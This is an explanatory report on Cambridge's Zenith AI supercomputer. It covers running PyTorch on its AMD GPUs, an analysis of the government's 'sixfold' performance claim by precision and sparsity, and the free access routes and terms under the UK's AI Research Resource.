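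Users next install their own packages for Python, the language of most AI research, because Zenith has no central collection of them. They also have to set the installer to keep its temporary files in project storage, because these can otherwise fill the small home directory. In November 2026 the University of Cambridge recommended a version of PyTorch that AMD had built for its own chips, and warned that the installation instructions on PyTorch's website sometimes lag behind AMD's releases.

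A one-line test then shows how many GPUs PyTorch can find, which should match the number requested. During the run, the monitoring tool `amd-smi` shows whether the GPUs are busy, which matters because a reserved GPU uses up the user's award even when idle.

PyTorch normally runs a separate copy of the program for each GPU. A launcher called `torchrun` starts the copies, numbers them and gives each one the details it needs to connect to the others. On Zenith, `torchrun` works only within a single node, so jobs that span several nodes need either Slurm's own launcher, `srun`, or `mpiexec`. Zenith has two versions of `mpiexec`, and only one works for these jobs.

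The fault probably lies in the software set-up rather than the network. According to TOP500's entry, the ranked test ran on 72 nodes with Open MPI, which also supplies the working version of `mpiexec`. An experienced user can work around the fault by changing a few lines in a script. A newcomer who has copied a standard PyTorch example may lose a day to the problem, but only if the job needs more than eight GPUs.

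### What code moves unchanged

A GPU cannot run a Python program directly. PyTorch breaks the program into operations such as matrix multiplication and passes them to the chipmaker's software, which includes fast routines for each operation and compilers that translate code into the chip's instructions. Nvidia's software is called CUDA, AMD's is ROCm and Intel's is oneAPI. CUDA is the oldest and most widely used, and many researchers have written only for it.

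AMD's version of PyTorch keeps Nvidia's names. On Zenith, a program set to use a "cuda" device runs on an AMD GPU, and the setting "nccl", named after Nvidia's software for communication between GPUs, also works. The University of Cambridge therefore tells users that code written for Nvidia GPUs generally runs unchanged. The same code would usually need some editing to run on Dawn, Cambridge's other machine, because PyTorch uses a different name, "xpu", for Dawn's Intel GPUs.

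The software below PyTorch differs between Nvidia's and AMD's chips. Some packages include their own CUDA routines for extra speed, and a version built for Nvidia's chips will not run on AMD's.

| Code written for Nvidia GPUs | What it needs on Zenith |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PyTorch program | Usually no changes |
| PyTorch program that uses `torchrun` across several nodes | A different launcher |
| Package with its own CUDA routines | A version built for ROCm, if one exists |
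| Program written directly in CUDA | Translation into AMD's similar language, HIP, then compiling and testing |

Translation tools can do much of the work in the last case, but the translated program may be slow. Programmers tune code to the size of a chip's fast internal memory and the number of calculations it does in one step, both of which differ between manufacturers.

Dawn's version of StackHPC's cloud software is a form of OpenStack, an open-source system. It lets staff assign servers to different services and create secure, separate areas for sensitive data. According to DatacenterDynamics, it also gives users a single control panel for Dawn and Cambridge's other computers. StackHPC's software doesn't help with porting, the work of adapting a program to another chip.

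### Is a mix of suppliers worth the trouble?

Narayan justified the choice of AMD chips by pointing to resilience. The Technology Secretary also cites resilience, along with access to technology and long-term economic security, in the foreword to the UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026).

The benefit comes mainly when the government next buys a machine, because installed chips keep working even if their maker raises its prices or runs short of stock. A buyer whose staff and researchers can already use AMD's chips does not have to accept Nvidia's price or delivery date. Having two suppliers also limits the damage if one company's chips or software have a serious security flaw.

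The mix does not reduce several risks. AMD and Nvidia are both American, and both rely on the Taiwanese company TSMC to make their most advanced chips. A change in US export rules or a crisis in Taiwan could therefore affect both companies. Nvidia also makes the InfiniBand equipment in Dawn and sells the faster generation that Zenith uses, so both machines depend on the company. A cooling failure at the Cambridge data centre could also stop both machines.

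AIRR's spending is about £225 million on Isambard-AI and £111 million on Dawn and Zenith together, which is very close to the two-to-one split between the market leader and its rivals that Calleja recommended. But about 90% of the GPUs in AIRR's two current machines, Isambard-AI and Zenith, are Nvidia's. If Isambard-AI failed, Zenith could take on only a small part of its work.

This policy gives the government bargaining power, but researchers do most of the porting. Most of the testimony about how much time they lose comes from people with a stake in the answer, so the loss is hard to establish. Calleja, for example, said that programs moved to Dawn surprisingly easily, but he had chosen its Intel chips.

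Dawn's record offers some independent support. The UK government says Dawn had supported over 350 projects by January 2026, so the unfamiliar chips did not keep researchers away. But the University of Cambridge says approved projects went to Bristol or Cambridge partly according to which machine suited them. Teams with code that was hard to move to Dawn's chips probably went to Bristol, so Dawn's figures would not reflect their difficulties.

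The evidence for AMD is better. Hosking's team had retrained its sea-ice model on Zenith by the launch in June. In 2024 the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, trained versions of its OLMo language model on AMD and Nvidia machines and got nearly identical results. But both groups had experienced engineers, so their success is weak evidence that a start-up with one programmer and a package that exists only for CUDA could do the same.

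AMD also has more large users than Intel, so it is more likely that someone else has already found and fixed a given problem. AMD's share of the TOP500 list exaggerates this advantage. Capacity reported that AMD powered 191 of the 500 systems in June, but that figure includes machines with AMD CPUs and Nvidia GPUs, such as Capella in Dresden.

More encouragingly, the two fastest machines on the TOP500 list, El Capitan and Frontier in the United States, use AMD GPUs, and laboratories there have spent years adapting scientific programs to them. Roach (2026) reported in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* that Lux, a new US Department of Energy machine, entered November's list in 14th place. Lux uses the same MI355X chips as Zenith, so Cambridge's users should benefit from fixes that AMD makes for a much larger customer.

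The weakest part of the UK's approach is how quickly it changed suppliers. UKRI dropped Dawn from the entry-level route only 15 months after the machine's full public service began. A team that adapted its code to Intel's chips in the summer of 2025 may already have to adapt it again. Calleja told DatacenterDynamics that big scientific programs have 30-year investment cycles, while hardware cycles last about four years. He therefore recommended oneAPI, which doesn't tie a program to one maker's chips.

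That advice should have protected Dawn's users from the change, but it may be hard to follow on Zenith. The University of Cambridge describes AMD's compilers as "essential for GPU codes" on Zenith and gives no instructions for oneAPI. Ordinary PyTorch programs are the safest choice for now, since moving one from Dawn to Zenith may take little more than changing the device name.

The government's next AIRR machine, a planned £750 million system, will combine several kinds of chip. Ministers say in the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* that they want British-designed chips to be a crucial part of it. DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026) sets aside £400 million for new and specialised hardware, mostly for running trained models. The remaining £350 million has to cover the data centre and chips from an established supplier. Calleja's split would have given the established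 supplier the larger share.

DSIT expects difficulties and has asked universities that want to host the system about their experience solving technical problems with new hardware. It also plans software to coordinate work across the different chips. Such software can send each job to a suitable chip, but someone still has to make the program run on that chip.

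## Is it six times more powerful?

Zenith is six times more powerful than Dawn only on a generous comparison. It scored about 1.8 times as high as Dawn on Linpack, the 64-bit test behind the TOP500 ranking. Its theoretical peak at 16 bits, the usual precision for training AI models, is about 1.7 times Dawn's. The ratio is close to six when Zenith's speed is taken at 8 bits and doubled for a feature called sparsity, while Dawn's is taken at 16 bits without sparsity. DSIT does not appear to have said which speeds it compared.

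A researcher moving from Dawn to Zenith may still notice a large difference, because each Zenith GPU is about three times as fast as a Dawn GPU in 16-bit calculations, although Zenith has fewer of them.

### Looking for an official basis

In January the UK government promised to raise AIRR's "supercomputing capacity at Cambridge sixfold", but gave no unit, numerical precision or starting figure. In the headline of its announcement, it said that the supercomputer itself would become six times more powerful. Computer Weekly's *Dawn supercomputer gets sixfold boost thanks to £36m funding injection* took this to mean a sixfold increase in Dawn's performance. At the launch in June, National Technology News attributed to the companies involved the slightly different claim that Zenith's AMD processors delivered six times the performance of its predecessor. AMD's announcement that day does not include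 that figure.

When Parliament asked DSIT in April for the "volume of compute capacity" at Dawn and Isambard-AI, Narayan replied with numbers of chips. The sixfold claim cannot be based on chip counts, because Zenith probably has 576 GPUs, a total worked out from its TOP500 entry, which is 56% of Dawn's 1,024.

A better candidate is the "AI exaflop", the unit in which DSIT sets its targets for AIRR. The department's roadmap does not give the unit's precision, but a 2023 presentation published by the Science and Technology Facilities Council (STFC) confirms that Isambard-AI's 21 exaflops are an 8-bit figure. Nvidia rates the H100, the GPU design in Isambard-AI, at 3,958 teraflops for 8-bit calculations with sparsity, and 5,448 of these GPUs make 21.6 exaflops. So an AI exaflop seems to mean peak 8-bit speed with sparsity.

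Published figures for Dawn in AI exaflops disagree. The University of Bristol's *UK's most powerful supercomputer launches in Bristol* (2025) gives 23 for Isambard-AI and Dawn together, which leaves about two for Dawn. An unsigned online map, *UK public-sector AI compute*, lists one. The makers' data sheets give a firmer answer, but the 64-bit results come first because they are the only ones here that Cambridge measured on the machines.

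### The 64-bit results

Linpack makes a computer solve a huge set of equations by eliminating one unknown after another. For *n* equations this takes about ⅔*n*³ operations, and dividing that number by the running time gives the speed. Operators choose *n*, and usually make it large enough to fill most of the memory because bigger problems keep the GPUs busier.

According to TOP500, Zenith solved about 4.64 million equations. The table of numbers for that problem takes up 173 terabytes, or 97% of the GPU memory in 72 nodes. The calculation needs about 6.7 × 10^19 operations, so it took roughly 32 minutes at the measured 34.77 petaflops. The University of Cambridge's entry for Dawn lists 3.93 million equations and 19.46 petaflops, which works out at about 35 minutes.

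The measured gain is therefore 34.77 ÷ 19.46, or 1.8. Zenith's theoretical peak is lower than Dawn's, at 46.16 petaflops against 53.85, a ratio of 0.86. Zenith scored higher in the test because it reached 75% of its peak, while Dawn reached only 36%.

The 1.8 figure somewhat overstates Zenith's advantage because Dawn scored such a low percentage of its peak. Dawn's score dates from its first weeks, and the engineers may well have been able to improve it later by tuning the software. At 75% of its peak, Dawn would have scored about 41 petaflops and beaten Zenith.

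AMD's priorities help explain why the newer machine has the lower 64-bit peak. Heise online's *AMD sacrifices classic computing power for AI in the Instinct MI350X/MI355X* reports that AMD halved the 64-bit speed of the chip's matrix circuits from the previous generation's level because AI programs do not use that precision. Nvidia had already made a similar choice. The MI355X still has about one and a half times the 64-bit peak of Dawn's Intel GPU, but Zenith has too few GPUs to match Dawn's total.

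Zenith entered the TOP500 in 68th place in June 2026. Dawn was 92nd in November 2025, and *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) puts it at 117th a year later. These ranks cannot show how many times faster one Cambridge machine is than the other.

### The makers' figures for AI

At lower precision, the comparison must use theoretical peaks. HotHardware's *Intel Unveils Xeon CPU Max And Data Center GPU Max* gives Intel's figures for the type of GPU in Dawn as 839 teraflops at 16 bits and 1,678 trillion operations a second at 8 bits. For the MI355X, AMD lists about 2.5 petaflops at 16 bits, 5 at 8 bits and 10.1 at 4 bits, and its brochure gives the more precise figures used below. Multiplying each figure by the number of GPUs gives the peak for the whole machine.

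| Precision | Zenith, petaflops | Dawn, petaflops | Zenith ÷ Dawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bits, measured | 34.77 | 19.46 | 1.8 |
| 64 bits, peak | 46.16 | 53.85 | 0.86 |
| 16 bits, peak | 576 × 2.517 = 1,450 | 1,024 × 0.839 = 859 | 1.7 |
| 8 bits, peak | 576 × 5.033 = 2,899 | 1,024 × 1.678 = 1,718 | 1.7 |
| 8 bits, peak with sparsity on Zenith | 576 × 10.066 = 5,798 | 1,718 | 3.4 |
| 4 bits on Zenith, 8 bits on Dawn | 576 × 10.066 = 5,798 | 1,718 | 3.4 |
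| 4 bits with sparsity on Zenith, 8 bits on Dawn | 576 × 20.133 = 11,596 | 1,718 | 6.7 |
| 8 bits with sparsity on Zenith, 16 bits on Dawn | 5,798 | 859 | 6.7 |

The 16-bit row is the fairest guide for most AI research. One AMD GPU has three times the peak speed of one Intel GPU, and Zenith has 56% as many GPUs, so its total peak speed is 1.7 times as high. The ratio is the same at 8 bits because both chips double their speed when the numbers are half as long.

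Dawn's 8-bit figure is for integers, so strictly its operations are not FLOPS. Intel lists 8-bit integers and two 16-bit floating-point formats for the chip's matrix circuits, but no 8-bit floating-point format. Integers are evenly spaced, whereas floating-point numbers lie closer together near zero and cover a much wider range. Training produces many tiny corrections alongside a few large ones, so it usually needs floating-point numbers. Integers work better for running a finished model, because engineers can measure and scale its values in advance.

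Intel lists no 4-bit format either. A Dawn user can store a model in 4-bit numbers to save memory, but the GPU has to convert them to a longer format before multiplying. The table therefore compares Zenith's 4-bit speed with Dawn's 8-bit speed.

### How sparsity doubles a speed

Many of the numbers in a trained neural network are close to zero, and setting some of them to exactly zero often does little harm. Chips such as the MI355X can skip some of the needless multiplications by zero if at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero. Lockwood lists this pattern, called 2:4 structured sparsity, among the chip's features.

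Suppose a program has to multiply the numbers 3, 0, 0 and 5 by 2, 4, 1 and 6 and add up the results:

3 × 2 + 0 × 4 + 0 × 1 + 5 × 6 = 36

The chip stores only the 3 and the 5, with their positions. It picks out the matching 2 and 6, does two multiplications and gets the right answer. But manufacturers count all four multiplications, so the advertised speed doubles.

Sparsity can make a model run faster, but only if the model has the right pattern of zeros. A researcher has to set half the numbers in the affected parts of the model to zero, and usually has to retrain it to recover lost accuracy. Ordinary PyTorch training doesn't do this, so a team that moves its existing code to Zenith should ignore the figures with sparsity.

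Intel's published rates for Dawn's GPU include no such doubling, so comparing advertised AI speeds gives Zenith an extra factor of two that most of its users will never get. At 4 bits, AMD's brochure gives a doubled speed of 20.1 petaflops, but its product page lists 10.1.

### Where "six" probably comes from

The speed quoted for Sunrise, the fusion supercomputer built to the same design, may show how Cambridge and its partners rate this hardware. UKAEA gives it as 6.76 exaflops from 672 GPUs, or 10.06 petaflops each. That matches AMD's figures for both 8-bit calculations with sparsity and 4-bit calculations without it. Computer Weekly describes Sunrise's speed as 8-bit, which suggests the figure assumes sparsity. At the same speed per GPU, Zenith's 576 GPUs would total 5.8 exaflops.

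Dawn would need a speed of about 0.97 exaflops for the ratio to be exactly six. The closest of its published speeds is its 16-bit peak of 0.86 exaflops, which gives a ratio of 6.7. Rounding the two machines' speeds to whole numbers gives six exaflops and one, which would explain the ratio of six. The online map's figure of one AI exaflop for Dawn fits this explanation, but the map gives no calculation and may repeat somebody else's rounding.

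When the partners called Dawn the UK's fastest AI supercomputer in 2023, Dell Technologies cited its theoretical 16-bit peak. Sixteen bits is also the lowest floating-point precision on Intel's list, so an official who took each machine's best-known AI speed from its publicity could have arrived at the sixfold figure without noticing that the precisions differed.

The ratio of 6.7 breaks down into three parts:

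1.7 (faster hardware) × 2 (8 bits instead of 16) × 2 (sparsity) ≈ 6.7

Only the 1.7 figure compares the machines on equal terms. Support for 8-bit floating point, which Dawn lacks, is an advantage for teams that can use it, but it doesn't speed up a program that stays at 16 bits.

Two other calculations give exactly six. DSIT may have based its claim on an earlier plan for 64 nodes, or 512 GPUs, which would give a ratio of 6.0 by the same mixed method. Or somebody may have compared single chips instead of whole machines. One MI355X at 8 bits, without sparsity, is six times as fast as one of Dawn's GPUs at 16 bits, and National Technology News applied the claim to the processors. But the new machine has far fewer chips than Dawn, so chips six times as fast would not give it six times the capacity.

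The exact matches are weaker evidence than they look, because ratios such as 3, 6 and 12 are easy to get when comparing these two designs. AMD's chip runs at 2.4 gigahertz and Intel's figures imply 1.6, a ratio of 1.5, and most other differences between the designs are powers of two. The rounded comparison of 5.8 exaflops with 0.86 is still the most likely source of the sixfold figure, because it uses methods that the partners are known to have applied to these designs.

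When both machines are measured in the government's own unit, as used for AIRR's national target, Zenith is 3.4 times as powerful as Dawn, not six times. At 8 bits, with sparsity where the chip has it, Zenith has 5.8 AI exaflops and Dawn has 1.7. Dawn's figure also explains the University of Bristol's total, since 21.6 + 1.7 = 23.3.

### Which machines count?

The ratios so far compare Zenith with Dawn. National Technology News reported the companies' claim as the same comparison, but DSIT promised an increase in AIRR's capacity at Cambridge, which could be a different one.

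If Dawn stays in use, Cambridge's capacity is the sum of both machines, and every ratio rises by one. Adding them was reasonable while new applicants could still get time on Dawn, but UKRI now offers entry-level time only on Isambard-AI or Zenith.

A stricter count would include only AIRR's share of Zenith, because the National Compute Resource (NCR) also paid for the machine. Neither UKRI nor Cambridge appears to have published how the two programmes divide its time, but the funding allows a rough estimate. Varsity reports that £16 million came from DSIT and £20 million from UKRI. If AIRR's share of GPU hours matches DSIT's share of the funding, AIRR gets 44% of Zenith, equivalent to 256 GPUs.

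| Measure (Dawn = 1) | All of Zenith | Zenith and Dawn together | AIRR's estimated share of Zenith |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bits, measured | 1.8 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| 16 bits, peak | 1.7 | 2.7 | 0.75 |
| 8 bits, with sparsity on Zenith | 3.4 | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| 8 bits with sparsity on Zenith, 16 bits on Dawn | 6.7 | 7.7 | 3.0 |

The last column is the least certain, but it matches the wording of the promise most closely. If the estimate is right and Dawn closes to AIRR users, they will have less 16-bit capacity at Cambridge than Dawn gave them. AIRR may have negotiated a larger share than its funding suggests. But even if it had the whole of Zenith, the increase would be sixfold only when calculated by the mixed method.

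The number of GPUs is a smaller source of doubt. If Zenith turned out to have 84 nodes, like Sunrise, its 16-bit peak would still be only twice Dawn's.

### What a user would notice

AIRR awards time in GPU hours, so a researcher with a fixed award will care more about the speed of each GPU than about the machine's total speed. At 16-bit precision, a Zenith GPU can do up to three times as many calculations in an hour as a Dawn GPU.

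Fine-tuning a model with seven billion parameters on a billion tokens of text needs roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or 4.2 × 10^19 in total. If each machine's chips ran at 40% of their 16-bit peak, the job would take about 12 GPU hours on Zenith and 35 on Dawn.

The chips may not reach the same percentage of their peak speeds. Lockwood lists a measured 263 teraflops at 16 bits for Dawn's type of GPU, from a pre-production version of the American machine Aurora. Lockwood does not specify whether this result covers the whole GPU or one of its two halves, which programs can use separately. The result is 63% of the peak if it covers one half and 31% if it covers both. The threefold gain is therefore an estimate, which a team can check by timing a short run of its own program.

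Generating text depends more on how quickly a GPU can read its memory. Zenith's GPU can read 8 terabytes a second, about 2.4 times the 3.28 that Intel gives for Dawn's. For a seven-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, this limits one user to about 570 tokens a second on a Zenith GPU and 230 on a Dawn GPU.

Teams whose software can train with 8-bit floating-point numbers without losing accuracy could get close to the advertised sixfold increase. At 8 bits, each Zenith GPU has six times the peak performance of a Dawn GPU working at 16 bits, even without sparsity. Teams would need to test their results carefully, because 8-bit training requires extra scaling to keep very small and very large values in range.

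Scientists who run 64-bit simulations should expect a smaller gain. Zenith's peak 64-bit speed per GPU is only 1.5 times Dawn's. The gain per GPU on the Linpack benchmark is 3.2-fold, but Linpack consists almost entirely of the large matrix calculations that GPUs do best, and Dawn scored poorly on it. Many simulations spend much of their time fetching data, and for those, Zenith's 2.4-fold advantage in memory speed may be a better guide.

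Zenith's faster GPUs also have to make up for a smaller supply of hours. Zenith can provide at most 13,824 GPU hours a day, compared with Dawn's 24,576. The queue can still move faster when a large job finishes in a third of the time and frees its GPUs for the next user. But a small experiment that never kept a Dawn GPU fully busy may run hardly any faster on Zenith, while occupying one of far fewer GPUs.

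## Who can use it free of charge, and on what terms?

Researchers at UK universities, companies and other eligible organisations can apply for free time on Zenith. In late 2026 they can apply through two routes. Gateway offers up to 10,000 GPU hours, and Rapid Access offers small and medium-sized companies up to 20,000. Both awards last three months. The government also makes much larger free awards, but on Isambard-AI or commercial cloud services.

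Users don't pay for computer time, but they get no money for staff, and companies have to cover part of their project's costs.

### The two routes to Zenith

UKRI designed Gateway for people who are new to AI supercomputers, or who want to test their code before asking for more computing time. The project leader must be under contract with an eligible organisation until after the project ends, which rules out hobbyists.

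An official briefly reviews each application. Applicants must explain what is new about their use of AI, what the project will produce and which government priorities it supports. UKRI and the business department, BIST, then sort the applications into three tiers and hand out the available hours every two weeks, starting with the top tier. If top-tier applicants request more hours than are available, the officials choose partly by lot and favour people who have never used AIRR. Applications in the middle tier may get any remaining hours, again partly by lot.

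UKRI aims to give successful applicants access about a month after they apply. It doesn't carry unsuccessful applications over to the next round, so those applicants have to apply again.

Rapid Access is faster and less selective. The company must be registered with Companies House. UKRI checks only that the project fits AIRR's purpose, would benefit from the computer time and raises no compliance concerns. Officials aim to review applications weekly and provide access within two weeks. In November 2025, UKRI was still planning to review them monthly and provide access within two months.

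The shorter target brings AIRR closer to the aim of access in "days to weeks", which Alam (2025) described in a talk on the programme. AI research moves so quickly that a rival may publish first while a team waits for a yearly call. These are targets, and UKRI does not appear to have published how long applicants actually wait.

On both routes, teams can ask for a start date up to a month after applying, but they can't postpone it once they have the award. UKRI grants extensions only in exceptional circumstances. A team that has used over 90% of its hours and still has time left on its award can ask once for 50% more, which would bring a full Gateway award to 15,000 hours and a Rapid Access award to 30,000.

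### Larger awards on other machines

Most of the free computing that the government has offered is not on Zenith.

| Route | Who may apply | Largest award | Time to use it | Where | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers in universities, companies and other organisations | 10,000 GPU hours | 3 months | Isambard-AI or Zenith | Open |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized companies | 20,000 GPU hours | 3 months | Isambard-AI or Zenith | Open |
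| Innovator | Researchers in universities, companies and other organisations | 150,000 GPU hours | 6 months | Isambard-AI or Dawn | Closed in January 2026 |
| AI open access call | Researchers in universities, companies and public bodies | 1.4 million GPU hours | 6 or 12 months | Isambard-AI | Closed in July 2026 |
| Cloud access call | Small and medium-sized companies | £400,000 of cloud credits | — | Commercial clouds | Closed in July 2026 |
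| Sovereign AI | Start-ups doing AI research in the UK | 1 million GPU hours | — | Isambard-AI | Round closed |
| National Compute Resource | Researchers in all fields | Not yet announced | — | Zenith and other university machines | In preparation |

The Innovator route was the next step up from Gateway. In *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers*, UKRI offered 2 million GPU hours in total, in awards of at least 50,000. It expected applicants to have already used a Gateway or Rapid Access award. Anyone who hadn't would spend the first month proving that their project worked at scale before getting the rest of the hours.

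Applicants for Innovator awards reviewed one another's proposals, a method called distributed peer review. Each applicant scored about five proposals, and UKRI rejected the application of anyone who failed to deliver their reviews on time. To stop applicants from marking down their rivals, UKRI put them into separate pools so that nobody reviewed a proposal competing with their own.

The *AI open access call* of summer 2026 took over Innovator's subjects and kept this method of review. It offered 8 million hours, all on Isambard-AI. An earlier UKRI call of the same size had also covered Dawn, so Cambridge has dropped out of the large awards for now. One likely reason is that applications closed in July, before Zenith's early access began in August. Zenith's size may be another, since a single award of 1.4 million hours would use more than a quarter of its annual capacity.

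The *Cloud access call*, a pilot open from 17 to 24 July, gave companies credits to spend with commercial providers. BIST planned to select around 20 projects, at a total cost of up to £8 million. Officials scored each application on its benefit to the UK, its likely impact, the difference public support would make and the team's ability to deliver. If there were too many good applications, they would hold a ballot. The Hartree Centre, a public computing centre in Cheshire, was to lend software engineers to projects that needed them. Gateway and Rapid Access do not promise this help.

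Start-ups with bigger plans can apply to Sovereign AI, the government's £500 million programme for British AI companies. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* lists the criteria as a company's importance to the UK, its growth plans, the quality of its research and its need for computing. The awards of up to a million hours are on Isambard-AI, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*.

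One of the first awards went to Cosine, a London company that builds AI models for programming. It got 500,000 GPU hours free of charge, and the government programme's venture arm secured an option to join Cosine's next funding round (Tarre, 2026, *UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push*).

Start-ups asked for far more computing than was available. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports over 200 applications in three months, for more than 67 million GPU hours. That is about 17 months of the entire Isambard-AI machine, whose 5,448 GPUs can provide at most 47.7 million hours a year. Sovereign AI responded by doubling the computing available to start-ups.

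UKRI also reserves time for some of its own award holders. According to UKRI's *Turing AI Pioneer Interdisciplinary Fellowships EOI for AI Research Resource*, researchers with a Turing AI Pioneer fellowship must begin with a Gateway award, which they use to learn the system and fix technical problems. Saran (2026) reported in *Government aims to make UK top spot for open source AI* that Narayan, the AI minister, announced funding in June 2026 for open-source developers to get access to computers.

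In both the Innovator and AI open access calls, which offer large awards, UKRI and the responsible department reserved the right to pause a project if the country urgently needed the machine for something else. They promised as much notice as possible and help with rescheduling. UKRI does not mention this risk for Gateway or Rapid Access.

### How AIRR and NCR share Zenith

No official split of Zenith's hours between AIRR and the National Compute Resource (NCR) seems to be public. *Applying to use high performance computing services*, UKRI's guidance for environmental scientists, said the agency was still developing the NCR access routes. The guidance covers events up to summer 2026.

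UKRI, not Cambridge, will decide who gets access. UKRI's *Application form for host sites for the Phase One* says that UKRI will set the access policies for NCR machines so that users have much the same experience at every site. The University of Cambridge tells prospective Zenith users to apply through outside bodies, and in November 2026 the only option it listed was an allocation from DSIT or UKRI.

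Gateway and Rapid Access are for AI projects, so a scientist who wants to run a conventional simulation has no obvious way to apply for Zenith yet, even though the NCR programme exists partly for such work. Until UKRI opens an NCR route, AIRR projects can probably use more of the machine than they will later.

The best available estimate of AIRR's eventual share of computing time is still 44%, which assumes that time is allocated in proportion to funding. UKRI could choose a different split, or let it vary with demand.

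### What an award amounts to

Three months have about 2,190 hours. A team that spread 10,000 GPU hours evenly over that time could keep four or five GPUs running without pause:

10,000 ÷ 2,190 = 4.6

A Rapid Access award is enough for nine GPUs, or slightly more than one Zenith node. The largest Innovator award would run 34 GPUs continuously for six months, and the largest open access award would run 160 GPUs for a year.

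Few teams use GPUs at a steady rate. They usually spend days preparing data or fixing code and then want many GPUs at once. With a Gateway award, a team could run a full node of eight GPUs for 52 days, or eight nodes for six and a half days. Running on all of Zenith would use up the award in about 17 hours.

A Gateway award is plenty for adapting an existing model. The fine-tuning example from the comparison with Dawn takes about 12 GPU hours on Zenith, so one award would cover more than 800 such runs. Training a large model from scratch would take far more. A common rule of thumb is to use 20 tokens of text per parameter, or 1.4 trillion tokens for a model with 70 billion parameters. At 40% of the GPU's peak 16-bit speed, that training would take about 160,000 GPU hours, or 16 full Gateway awards.

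UKRI awards the same number of hours on Isambard-AI and Zenith, but a team can do more with them on Zenith because its GPUs are faster. Nvidia's figure for the GPU design in Isambard-AI works out at about 990 teraflops for 16-bit calculations without sparsity, compared with 2,517 for Zenith's AMD chip. An hour on Zenith can therefore provide up to two and a half times as much computation. A team whose software runs only on Nvidia's chips could lose that advantage while adapting the software for AMD's.

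Zenith's probable 576 GPUs can provide about 5 million GPU hours a year:

576 × 24 × 365 = 5,045,760

That would be enough for about 500 full Gateway awards a year if the machine ran constantly and had no other users. With 10% downtime and a 44% share for AIRR, the number falls to about 200 a year, or eight every fortnight. Each full Rapid Access award takes the place of two Gateway awards. UKRI could approve more projects if many teams leave some of their hours unused.

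The commercial value of an award depends on the cloud price, which varies with supplier and contract length. At an assumed £3 per GPU hour, a full Gateway award would be worth £30,000 and a Rapid Access award £60,000. Each £1 change in the hourly price changes the value of the Gateway award by £10,000. The assumed price is reasonably consistent with the government's other offers, because at that rate the £400,000 in the cloud call would buy about 133,000 GPU hours, close to the largest Innovator award.

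### What "free" leaves out

DSIT requires all AIRR projects to take place in the UK and aim to benefit the country. UKRI also expects teams to vet their partners, including foreign ones, to protect sensitive research.

UKRI also caps awards to companies at a percentage of the project's total cost, and the company has to fund the rest. Computer time has a market value, so giving it to a business free of charge counts as a subsidy, and the Subsidy Control Act 2022 limits what public bodies can give. The cap is lower for large companies and for experimental development, the stage closest to a finished product. Universities are exempt from the cap.

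The table shows what a company would have to contribute if UKRI valued a full Gateway award at £30,000. For a small company doing a feasibility study, for example, the award can make up at most 70% of the project's cost, so the project would have to cost at least £42,900, with the company paying £12,900 of that.

| Company size | Cap for feasibility studies and industrial research | Company pays at least | Cap for experimental development | Company pays at least |
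|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro or small | 70% | £12,900 | 45% | £36,700 |
| Medium | 60% | £20,000 | 35% | £55,700 |
| Large | 50% | £30,000 | 25% | £90,000 |

A Rapid Access award is twice as big, so the contributions double. A small company using all 20,000 hours to develop a product would need to contribute about £73,000.

A start-up may be able to count engineers it already employs, because UKRI welcomes software development and AI training for staff as project costs. The rule is hardest on founders with no paid staff, because a project with low costs qualifies for only a small award.

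University teams don't have to match the award, but they still need staff. Someone has to write the application, prepare the data, install the software and perhaps adapt the code to AMD's chips. An engineer who costs £80,000 a year to employ costs £20,000 over three months, two-thirds of the assumed value of the computer time. If setup takes the first three weeks of the award, almost a quarter of the time is gone before the main work starts.

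Salmon reports that the vast majority of users in a government-commissioned survey said the benefits of access outweighed the time and resources needed to get it. But a survey of users leaves out people who failed to get an award or gave up on the application form, and they would probably be less positive.

### Who gets in

In its report on the £36 million, Varsity wrote that Cambridge, Oxford and the three biggest research universities in London accounted for 82% of early use of AIRR. If that is right, the national programme at first mainly served five rich universities in one part of the country.

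The 82% figure is hard to check because Varsity named no source for it, and neither DSIT nor UKRI appears to have published it. It is also unclear whether it refers to projects, people or GPU hours, and whether it covers both of AIRR's machines. Until someone produces the original data, writers should attribute the figure to Varsity and not present it as an official statistic.

Even if the figure is accurate, it may describe a small trial. Between January and early June 2025, almost 60 projects used about 100,000 GPU hours on the first part of Isambard-AI, according to TechFinitive's *How the Isambard-AI supercomputer is being used*. That equals ten full Gateway awards, and the finished machine could provide it in less than a day. With so few hours, two or three big projects could account for most of the use. One of the flagship projects, a language model for public services called BritLLM,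 had a University College London professor on its team.

Use has since spread. Salmon cites an evaluation by the consultants London Economics, which found that 43 universities had 414 projects on Dawn and Isambard-AI. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* reports that after its first year, Isambard-AI alone had around 1,000 projects and over 4,000 users, including some from companies.

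These numbers show that many universities now have some access, but not how evenly it is shared. If five universities still had 82% of the 414 projects, they would have about 339, and the other 38 universities would share the remaining 75, about two each. The count of 43 universities is consistent with that split or a fairly even one. A list of GPU hours by university would show which is closer to the truth, but none seems to be public.

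The rules could spread access more widely or concentrate it. Gateway's preference for first-time users helps universities that have had little access so far, and the lottery gives less famous applicants in the same tier a fair chance. But UKRI sets no limit on applications from one organisation, so a university with hundreds of AI researchers can submit far more than one with five. In the AI open access call, reviewers also gave credit for previous use of GPUs, which favours teams that already had them.

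Competition for Gateway awards may be getting tougher. Salmon reports that AIRR had enough capacity during the period London Economics studied, but that the consultants already saw signs of a shortage as Sovereign AI and other schemes allocated more time. The number of Gateway hours available each fortnight depends on how busy the machines are, so large awards to start-ups on Isambard-AI can leave fewer hours for newcomers, more of whom are then sent to Zenith.

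## What have researchers and companies done with the national AI supercomputers?

Researchers have used the national AI supercomputers to study how attackers can corrupt language models, forecast sea ice and financial markets, and look for better cancer vaccines. The clearest results so far come from Isambard-AI. Official statements overstate Dawn's success with its two best-known projects. The cancer vaccine team has published a plan but no results, and the sea-ice system first beat conventional forecasts before Dawn existed.

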